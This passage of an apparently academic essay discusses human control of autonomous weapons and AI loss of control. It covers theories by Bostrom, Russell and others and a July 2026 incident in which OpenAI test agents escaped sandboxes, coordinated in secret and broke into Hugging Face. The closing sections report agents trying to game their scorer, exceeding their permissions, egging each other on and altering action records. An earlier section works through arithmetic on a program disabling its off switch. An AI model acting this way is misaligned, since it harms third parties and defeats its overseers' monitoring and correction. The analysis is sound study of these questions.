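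Placing systems on a single line between human and machine control, however, again assumes that more of one means less of the other. Suppose a program shows a planner where the residents of a district have moved since yesterday, and she cancels a strike that she would otherwise have approved. The machine has done more, and she has also gained influence over who gets hurt. A single line could not show both increases, but Shneiderman's chart could, because it has separate axes for automation and human control.

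Suchman thinks reformers who focus on the operator frame the problem too narrowly. In "Il/legal War", a chapter in Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), she stands by her earlier argument that autonomous weapons cannot comply with the laws of war. She still values the demand for meaningful human control as a way to resist further automation, but she argues that it rests on the assumptions that warfare can be rational and controlled and that the war is legitimate. She would extend human control to democratic government, so that the people in whose name a war is fought have the deciding say over it.

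Her main case is the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. A missile that hit exactly the building its operator had chosen would meet most definitions of meaningful human control. But the governments that ordered the invasion had justified it by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which it did not.

The Iraq war was not simply a failure of democratic procedure. The US Senate had authorised it by 77 votes to 23, and the House of Commons voted for it too. But legislators can have authority without good information, as Captain Rogers did on the Vincennes. Suchman's proposal therefore requires both a vote and a public and legislature that can find out whether what they hear is true.

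Democratic control cannot replace control over the weapon, because a well-informed parliament might approve a just war and still have no way to stop a drone from attacking a bus. A perfect off switch would not make an unjust war acceptable either. Suchman's argument is best read as extending control to the decision to fight, in addition to the conduct of each attack.

### A difference between agents

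Some defenders of human control argue that how well operators perform matters little, because people and machines differ in kind. The philosopher Fiorella Battaglia holds that a machine's operational autonomy does not meet the conditions for moral autonomy. A drone may select a route, recognise a tank and fire without help, but it does not consider whether it ought to be fighting and cannot answer for what it has done.

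Engineering progress threatens this position less than it did the Fitts list, whose human column became shorter as machines improved. Making a drone twice as good at recognising tanks does not bring it closer to having views about the war. Someone who treats autonomy as a matter of degree, as Wheeler does, may reply that machines could eventually acquire moral autonomy too. But they would need new abilities that better targeting would not provide, such as reflecting on their goals and revising them.

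Even if Battaglia is right, this establishes only a distinction between agents, not the categorical distinction between controllers. The kind of agent each party is does not determine how many of them are in control. A shepherd and a sheepdog differ in kind, and only the shepherd can owe an apology if the flock ruins a neighbour's garden. But both control the flock at the same time, since the shepherd decides where it should go and the dog corrects sheep that stray. Two drivers, by contrast, are agents of the same kind, and usually only one of them can steer the car.

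Confusing the two distinctions can lead to bad rules. For example, someone who concludes that only people should have control because only people can be responsible would have to reject the hospital safeguard that Smith described.

### The soldier in the comparison

Schwarz also argues, following the philosopher Alexander Leveringhaus, that people can show mercy or pity towards an enemy they could lawfully kill, and machines cannot. In 2023 the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller replied to arguments of this sort. He said that critics of autonomous weapons compare the machines to an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, feels no destructive emotions and reliably does what he has decided to do. Real soldiers get tired and frightened, and psychologists have documented their biases for decades.

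Plenty of evidence supports Heller's description. In a 2006 US Army survey of forces in Iraq, only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. A machine would not want revenge for a dead friend. Heller's point also weakens the case of some critics of human control, because the automation bias they find in operators is a human failing that would disappear if the operator were removed.

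Neil Renic and Schwarz published a reply to Heller in 2025. Their case for the human role does not depend on soldiers being kind. In work from 2023 that Bode summarises, they had argued that using AI in war makes killing systematic and routine and turns people into technical objects, and that this reduces the moral agency of both those who kill and those they target. Atrocities do not always come from too much passion, and someone who calmly processes a list of targets may do more harm than someone who loses his temper, so removing passion is not a complete remedy.

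Both sides can cite the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers murdered hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers. No one who idealises human judgment can easily explain the massacre, and a machine that followed the laws of war perfectly would have prevented it. But Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and had the villagers flown to safety, whereas a machine that followed its orders would have had no one like him to stop it.

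A fair comparison should also consider how errors are distributed. Suppose 1,000 soldiers at checkpoints each wrongly fire on 2 out of every 100 harmless cars, and 1,000 copies of a program fire on 1 out of 100. The program has half the soldiers' error rate, but its copies may all fire on the same model of farm truck, whereas soldiers' mistakes vary. If farmers in one province all drive that truck, the program could kill far more people there than the soldiers would. However, engineers could correct every copy in one night, which no army can do with soldiers.

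Heller is therefore right that defenders of human control need evidence about real soldiers. But his charge that they idealize soldiers does not refute those who think it wrong in itself for a machine to select a human victim, because they would object even to a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. That belief is hard to defend to the people such a machine would have saved.

### Control before launch

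If operators are as unreliable as Schwarz and Heller both suggest, one response is to stop depending on them during an attack. In 2026 the philosopher Nathan Wood argued that weapons do not need live human control, and defended using them "off the loop", or without anyone supervising them. Umbrello (2021) had reached a similar conclusion by counting the control that military planners and designers exercise in advance, which on his account makes even "full" autonomy unproblematic.

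Artillery makes this view more plausible. A gunner cannot call back a shell, but the law accepts shells because the gunner can know roughly where they will land and who is there. By the same reasoning, the law might accept a weapon that loses its radio link, provided the commander who releases it knows what it will attack, where and for how long.

How long she can rely on that knowledge depends on the place. Suppose civilians enter the target area at random, at an average rate of *r* per hour. If the area is empty at launch, the probability that nobody has entered after *t* hours is *e*^(−*rt*). The rates in the table are invented.

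| Place | Arrivals per hour | Still empty after 30 minutes | Still empty after 9 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 0.01 | 99.5% | 91% |
| Desert road | 0.1 | 95% | 41% |
| Edge of a town | 5 | 8% | almost 0% |

The newer version of the Harpy can search for about nine hours. A commander who had carefully checked a desert road would have a good basis for a half-hour attack but a poor one for a nine-hour attack, though the weapon is equally autonomous in both. Near a town, she would need a live link or a weapon that could reliably recognise civilians. So those who deny that live control is necessary are right about some weapons in some places, but no level of autonomy separates those cases from the ones where live control is needed.

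The engineer and former US Navy pilot Mary Cummings wanted to establish reliable recognition. Schwarz relies on her research into automation bias, as do Hälterlein and Weber, but Cummings drew a different lesson from operators' weaknesses. In 2019 she proposed replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", under which people would have to show through rigorous testing that a weapon performs well enough before anyone may use it.

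Certification, which takes place over weeks rather than seconds, would have addressed several faults that operators had no time to correct, such as the Patriot's overly broad criteria for recognising missiles. But testers need about 3,000 trials without an error to be 95 per cent confident that a weapon attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 attempts, since a weapon that erred once in 1,000 would pass that many trials only about 5 per cent of the time. They would have to repeat at least some of the trials after every software update. The trials must also resemble the war in which soldiers will use the weapon, and an enemy will try to create conditions that the trials did not cover.

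Certifiers, like anyone who controls a weapon only in advance, cannot step in to protect a particular family whose car resembles a missile launcher. A state could require both certification and a way to call off long attacks. Cummings's argument shows that the operator's veto is not enough, but the veto could still sometimes be useful.

### What the diplomats wrote

In 2023 the members of the UN convention on conventional weapons asked a group of experts to agree by consensus on elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group could therefore write rules before anyone decided whether they would be binding.

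Support for binding rules grew as the group worked. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 members of the convention among them. Russia and the United States were among the states that opposed new binding rules because they considered existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint that month.

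The same report quoted the draft's central phrase, "context appropriate human judgment and control", which combines the Pentagon's preferred word, "judgment", with the campaigners', "control". By July the group had a draft of its final report, which the ICRC described in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Paragraph 36 of the draft required human judgment and control over lethal autonomous weapons and listed four measures for putting this requirement into practice. Other paragraphs prohibited using the weapons if their effects could not be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require. The draft also required realistic testing and adequately predictable target selection. In Human Rights Watch's statement to the last session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty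 called the draft's structure, with its emphasis on the role of humans, a valuable framework. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told a later meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

Comparing this requirement with the definition of the weapons clarifies what the draft means by control. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft from the previous December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The text regulates the use of such weapons, so control cannot mean intervening in those tasks. If it did, no weapon that fitted the definition could meet the requirement, and the text would amount to a total ban. It must therefore allow people to exercise control in some other way, such as by testing the weapon and deciding where and when to release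 it.

The text is therefore closer to Cummings's view, and to the tracking and tracing conditions of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, than to a rule that a person must approve each shot. It does not rely on the categorical distinction, since a person can control the use of a weapon that selects its own targets. It also does not name a level of autonomy at which human control ends.

The older categorical distinction between human and machine control still appears in statements about the draft text. In the paper endorsing the draft, the ICRC also urged states to ensure that warfare is "governed by humans, not machines". The phrase is clear as a slogan, but it gives little guidance on a weapon that finds a tank by itself after a person has tested, limited and released it.

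The ICRC's own amendments, which are more precise, would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily and then returns to civilian use. A weapon launched at the bus may arrive after the soldiers have left, whereas a tank remains a military object. The restriction reduces the need for live control by limiting attacks to targets whose status seldom changes. An earlier draft included this restriction, but the July draft contained neither it nor a ban on targeting people.

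The ICRC wanted the convention's Review Conference in November 2026 to use the report as a basis for negotiating a binding instrument in 2027. Whether or not the rules become binding, states have to settle how much control the context requires. Governments can use the same phrase to argue that testing and a time limit are enough for a long-range weapon with no radio link, or that a person should be able to call off the attack.

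## Losing control of artificial intelligence, 2014–2026

Some writers on artificial intelligence worry about a machine that could receive an order to turn back but would stop people from enforcing it, unlike a missile with no radio link, which cannot receive the order at all. They call the task of preventing such resistance the control problem. Their critics think the worry overlooks the role of people, or that nobody ever had such control. Both sides argued largely from hypothetical machines until July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers.

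### A machine with the wrong goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of the problem in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that intelligence and goals vary separately, so a machine could be extremely good at achieving goals that people would not approve of. He also argued that some steps are useful for almost any goal, such as staying switched on, keeping the goal unchanged and acquiring money or computing power. A machine that planned well enough might take those steps even if nobody had asked it to. In his worst case, the machine improves its own design, conceals its plans while people can still stop it, and acts openly once they can't.

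Arithmetic shows why a machine might prevent people from switching it off. Suppose a program scores 100 points if it finishes a task and nothing if someone switches it off first, and that the chance of being switched off is 10 per cent. If the program leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 90. If it can disable the switch and loses only 2 points for the time this takes, its expected score is 98. A program that always picks the plan with the highest expected score will disable the switch, even without any fear of death or desire for power, because the scoring includes no penalty for doing so.

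Samuel's reply to Wiener, that a machine has no will, does not answer this example, because the calculation does not involve a will. But the example assumes that the program has information about the switch, can disable it, and compares plans only by their scores. An ordinary chess program meets only the last condition.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), blamed the risk of losing control of AI on the usual way of building it, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective. *A new control problem?* (Nyholm, 2022) recounts his comparison with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Russell proposed that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and treat their behaviour as evidence of it.

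To see how this could protect the switch, suppose an assistant has a plan with a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −20. Only the owner can tell which it is.

- If the assistant acts at once, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it proposes the plan and lets her switch it off, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

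An assistant that aims to benefit its owner therefore does best by leaving the switch to her, because her decision is evidence of whether its plan is good. If it were already certain that the plan was good, it would gain nothing by waiting. The advantage of waiting also depends on her judgment. If she decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 7 − 13*e*, which is less than the value of acting at once if she is wrong more than about 46 per cent of the time. Russell's proposal thus gives a machine a reason to accept correction, but that reason is weaker if the machine is confident about what people want or if people often make mistakes.

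The control problem requires only a version of one of the three claims about control, the break. There must be a point after which people cannot correct a particular machine, but that point is not a fixed level of autonomy. Two equally autonomous machines could differ in whether people can correct them if one treated its owner's attempt to turn it off as an obstacle and the other treated it as evidence about what the owner wants. The problem does not require the categorical distinction, since an owner might still direct most of what a machine does after losing the power to turn it off. Nor does it require control to be zero-sum, because a machine could ruin its owner's plans and also fail at its own task.

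The argument doesn't rely on technological determinism either. A single laboratory might build such a machine even if it could easily have built something else. Someone who predicts that laboratories will build one must also make a claim about history, such as that competition leaves them little choice. Refuting that prediction would be good news, but it would not show that the machine would be safe.

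### Leaving people out

Deborah Johnson, who had written with Noorman about military robots, and Mario Verdicchio of the University of Bergamo think that much of the fear of AI comes from describing it badly. In *AI Anxiety*, they trace the fear to three mistakes. One is "sociotechnical blindness", which means overlooking the people and institutions that make a program work. They compare Bostrom's scenario to a stock exchange in which trading programs keep running after people have lost interest in money and the companies behind the shares have gone. Another is jumping to an endpoint, such as superintelligence, without considering the many decisions people would have to make on the way.

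The last mistake is to confuse kinds of autonomy. *Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017) uses small programs to explain the kind that machines have. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers needs no help while it runs, but it isn't autonomous, because its programmer decided every step beforehand. A program that buys shares in whichever company looks best determines its steps from market data as it runs. If two companies tie, it might ask its user to choose, pick the first in alphabetical order, or pick at random. If it doesn't ask, it is more autonomous and harder to predict, but it still has no free will or interests of its own.

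Johnson and Verdicchio accuse the AI researcher Steve Omohundro of confusing machine autonomy with human autonomy. In his scenario, a chess robot with a drive to protect itself becomes a killer because its score gives no weight to murder. They reply that a robot's "drive" is only a metaphor, and that somebody would have had to give the robot a knife, an arm, sensors to locate a victim, and software to connect the arm and sensors.

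This question works well for a robot in a workshop but less well for a program that writes and runs code, which may be able to acquire new tools by itself. The stock exchange comparison has a similar limit. It suggests that machines could not run an economy for long without people, but a machine could cause irreversible harm while it still depends on human help. The account of Bostrom's argument also describes a machine that acquires new goals without direction, while his argument mainly concerns a machine that keeps its original goal. As for the confusion between human and machine autonomy, the program that disabled its switch had only machine autonomy.

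Johnson and Verdicchio's conclusion is more moderate than their title suggests. They accept that badly bounded AI "can go out of human control", and that people will lose more by switching it off as they come to depend on it. They want the public to worry about the people who design, test and release AI. This is compatible with Russell's view, since he too blames designers who specify the wrong objective.

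### Control that nobody had

Edward Lee, an engineer at Berkeley, doubts that any of the people behind a technology are in charge of it. In *Are We Losing Control?*, Lee (2022) admits that for most of his 40 years of writing software he thought of his programs as his own creations. He now compares this to taking credit for a bag of groceries while ignoring the farms, roads and shops that made it possible. He calls this illusion "digital creationism". In his view, technology evolves much as species do, and engineers mostly supply the mutations.

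Lee borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain about fishing boats in Brittany. Builders copied the boats that came back, not the ones that sank, so one could say that the sea designed the boats. Lee suggests that teenagers may likewise have shaped Facebook more than its engineers did. He concludes, "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." *Are We In Control?* (Lee, 2024) adds that making every design decision ethically would give little assurance against bad outcomes.

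Lee's claim is about history, not about a particular machine. A skipper with no say over how Breton boats developed could still steer one into harbour, and could lose that ability if the rudder broke. Lee also thinks that people can nudge technology with laws, incentives and education, as a gentle push can turn a supertanker. If these nudges reliably move technology in the direction people want, they seem to be a weak kind of control.

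Sven Nyholm, a philosopher then at Utrecht, thinks that control has several dimensions and that having more of it is not always good. Control over a thing may depend on whether it follows a person's wishes, whether the person understands it and can monitor it, how precisely and how often they can intervene, and whether they can change or stop it. People can have a lot of one dimension and little of another. A householder, for example, may be able to stop a heating system instantly but have no idea how it works. Different people may also hold different dimensions of control over the same thing. Control can be direct, like turning a steering wheel, or indirect, like instructing a chauffeur, and it may hold in all conditions or only in some, such as fine weather. On this account, a single number for "human control" leaves out most of what matters.

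Nyholm also observes that controlling oneself is usually a virtue, while controlling another person completely is wrong. He concludes that it may be distasteful to want full control over a robot made to look and act like a person, because of what that would symbolise. Control over an AI system might be good in itself, however, if people could regard it as a form of self-control. The point about humanoid robots does little to answer Bostrom and Russell, who worry about machines of any shape. Nyholm accepts that losing control of a machine that is plainly a tool is typically risky. He shows that "as much control as possible" is a poor general aim, but he does not show that people could safely do without the ability to stop a dangerous machine.

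### Setting goals and reaching them

Most writers on loss of control do not define control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because buying tickets is not a reliable way to win. Control also depends on who has the goal and at what level. A delivery driver who steals his load controls the lorry, but his employer has lost control of the deliveries.

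They give four requirements for control, and each can fail separately.

| Requirement | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| Setting goals and changing them when necessary | A tourist stuck in traffic keeps racing for a flight he should have rebooked |
| A working loop of sensing, deciding and acting | A thermostat's sensor breaks |
| Enough capacity to deal with whatever the surroundings produce | A heater is too weak for a blizzard |
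| Sufficiently aligned goals among the parts of a system | The driver steals the parcels |

The third requirement comes from the cybernetician Ross Ashby, who called it requisite variety. It covers speed and number as well as strength. A powerful heater would fail if its thermostat took one reading a year, and an air defence system that can shoot down any single missile may fail against a thousand at once.

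Chin and colleagues mention research journals swamped with AI-generated submissions, a case in which people can lose control without any machine gaining it. Suppose a journal receives 60 genuine papers a week and its reviewers can assess 80. Then people using text generators begin sending it 60 fabricated papers a week as well. Submissions now exceed the reviewers' capacity by 40 a week, so after 50 weeks the backlog is 2,000 papers and a new paper has to wait 25 weeks. The editors could clear the queue by halving the time spent on each paper, but if hurried reviewers miss one fabrication in five, the journal will accept 12 fabricated papers a week.

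The editors can no longer achieve their reasonable goal of publishing sound research promptly. They first ran short of capacity, and when they hurried to compensate, they also became worse at detecting fabrications. The text generator did not take over the journal, since it has no policy on what the journal should publish and would produce a birthday poem just as readily. Some of the cheats gained a publication, but they do not run the journal either. In the notation used for the three claims, *h* has fallen and *m* is still zero, so their sum has fallen, which contradicts the zero-sum assumption. The loss need not be permanent, since a refundable deposit for each submission might deter most of the cheats within weeks.

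One objection is that the definition is too broad. A bakery that loses its customers to a better bakery has failed to achieve its goal, but few people would say it had lost control. If every frustrated goal counts, "AI loss of control" will cover ordinary competition and bad luck, which may obscure the special danger of a machine that resists correction. The definition also has trouble with people who, as Winner feared, adjust their goals to what they can get. Someone who gave up every ambition that AI had made difficult would still be setting and achieving goals very reliably. Chin and colleagues do count replacing productive goals with unproductive ones as a failure, but then somebody has to judge which goals are productive.

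Officials use narrower definitions of losing control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) collects them. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, written by an international group of experts, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The flooded journal meets neither definition, because anyone can still close the text generator. So people can keep control of an AI system while losing control of something they care about. The reverse is also possible if the system they cannot stop is harmless.

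### A slow version

Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a larger and slower loss in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies and states serve ordinary people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills those roles more cheaply, competition gives every firm and government a reason to rely on people less. Even if no machine rebelled, people could end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", a phrase that Chin and colleagues quote.

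If a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages, a general strike would soon empty the treasury, so ministers have to listen to workers. If AI takes over most work and taxes on wages supply only 10 per cent, the same strike is a nuisance. Workers have lost influence, but the ministers and the owners of the machines may have gained it, rather than AI. Lee's question about who "we" are is useful here because most people could lose influence without everyone losing it.

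Gradual disempowerment and the flooded journal both happen without a machine that seeks control. The journal's editors can still remedy the problem by imposing a deposit, but people who have lost their influence over governments may be unable to get any remedy adopted. Unlike Russell, Kulveit and colleagues also rely on a claim about history, because the process continues only if competition keeps pushing firms and states in the same direction. Oil states offer a rough precedent, since governments funded by oil often take little notice of taxpayers. Norway is an exception, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Its example suggests that people who act early can keep their influence. The process may therefore have no single point at which human control ends, yet still become harder to reverse every year.

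### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran them as agents, programs that choose and carry out their own steps, in isolated virtual computers. Some agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, sent three people to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' behaviour.

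According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared internal service and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that turned out to be impossible. They looked for a way to cheat the program that would score them, shared what they learned and divided up the work.

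The agents already had the answers they needed to pass, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. (Words such as "believed" are shorthand for what the agents' written reasoning contained.) METR found that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack did not help their scores. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused. In one case described by OpenAI, an agent stopped because it had no permission to harm an outside company, but resumed after another agent told it to go ahead.

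Human decisions had made much of this possible. OpenAI chose to run the tests with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products, to measure what the models could do. It gave the agents access to a shared service that was connected to the internet. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Training had also rewarded some similar cheating earlier. OpenAI had software that monitored agents' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

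Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. In late May, one internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, heavy use by agents knocked out the shared service. The managers who dealt with the failure, unaware of the messages, had the service repaired and restarted the tests. Agents were communicating again by 8 July.

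Nyholm's dimensions help to separate what OpenAI had lost by the middle of July from what it still had.

| Dimension of control | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| Do the agents follow instructions? | Hundreds did not, though some refused to join the attack |
| Does the company understand what is happening? | Not until 19–20 July |
| Can it monitor them? | Yes, but it had not applied its best monitoring |
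| Can it intervene? | Yes, but the agents soon got round its repair of the shared service |
| Can it stop them? | Yes, once it knew there was something to stop |

The attack began on 11 July, but OpenAI's security alert did not come until 19 July. The company then started to shut down the tests, and the next day it linked them to the attack on Hugging Face. For eight days OpenAI could have shut down the tests but saw no reason to, the predicament Wiener described in 1960. METR reports that the attack wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face also had some power to stop the attack. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and was told they no longer worked.

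### Two readings of the same week

Those who see a real break in control can point out that nobody at OpenAI or Hugging Face chose the target, approved the attack or knew that OpenAI's agents were behind it. OpenAI wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". One of the outside investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The agents' behaviour also partly fits Bostrom's argument, because some stopped working on their tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful later, although their assigned goal was only to pass a test.

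The case fits only part of his argument. OpenAI's summary describes no agent that prevented staff from ending its run. The agents did look for ways to alter the records of their actions, and METR found small alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. But Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026) reports that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scoring program. Under the EU's wording, OpenAI lost the ability to direct its models reliably but not to shut them down. Under the stricter wording of the International AI Safety Report, it did not lose control, because there was a clear way to regain it.

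The rival reading is that a sociotechnical system failed. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Johnson and Verdicchio advise observers to "follow the humans", and people were involved at almost every step, from setting impossible tasks to restarting the tests. The unused monitoring resembles the emergency brake that Uber had switched off in Tempe. OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure during such tests when it gave them the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT. If the same model can be that much safer in a different setup, its autonomy alone did not cause the break-in.

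That figure comes from an experiment OpenAI ran itself after the event, and METR did not assess the company's safeguards. Even if the figure is right, it may be less reassuring than it sounds. If 5 per cent of agents would attack infrastructure without the extra protection and 0.05 per cent with it, the number of attackers among 20,000 agents would fall from 1,000 to 10. Even a few agents may matter, since in July one agent started the main message board and more than 50 others joined it within hours.

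The two readings are compatible, because one describes what OpenAI could not do for eight days and the other explains how it got into that position. A driver whose brakes fail because the garage skipped an inspection has still lost control of the car. The critics are right that people made the incident possible, but this does not show that people were in control during it. OpenAI also supplied only part of what the agents used. It trained them and gave them a task that involved breaking into software, but they found the credentials for Hugging Face themselves.

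The incident does not support the idea that exactly one party is in control. The agents gained access to servers that Hugging Face still ran, and OpenAI could have ended the agents' runs at any time. The agents also did not gain all the control that OpenAI lost. They interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to pause. By Chin and colleagues' definition, the agents did not control their main project either, because they never found out how the scorer worked.

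OpenAI has since clarified who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. After the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company eventually wants software to shut down dangerous runs without waiting for a person. People would then no longer decide when to stop a run, but they would gain a way to stop dangerous ones that they lacked in practice in July, provided that agents cannot tamper with the records the software relies on.
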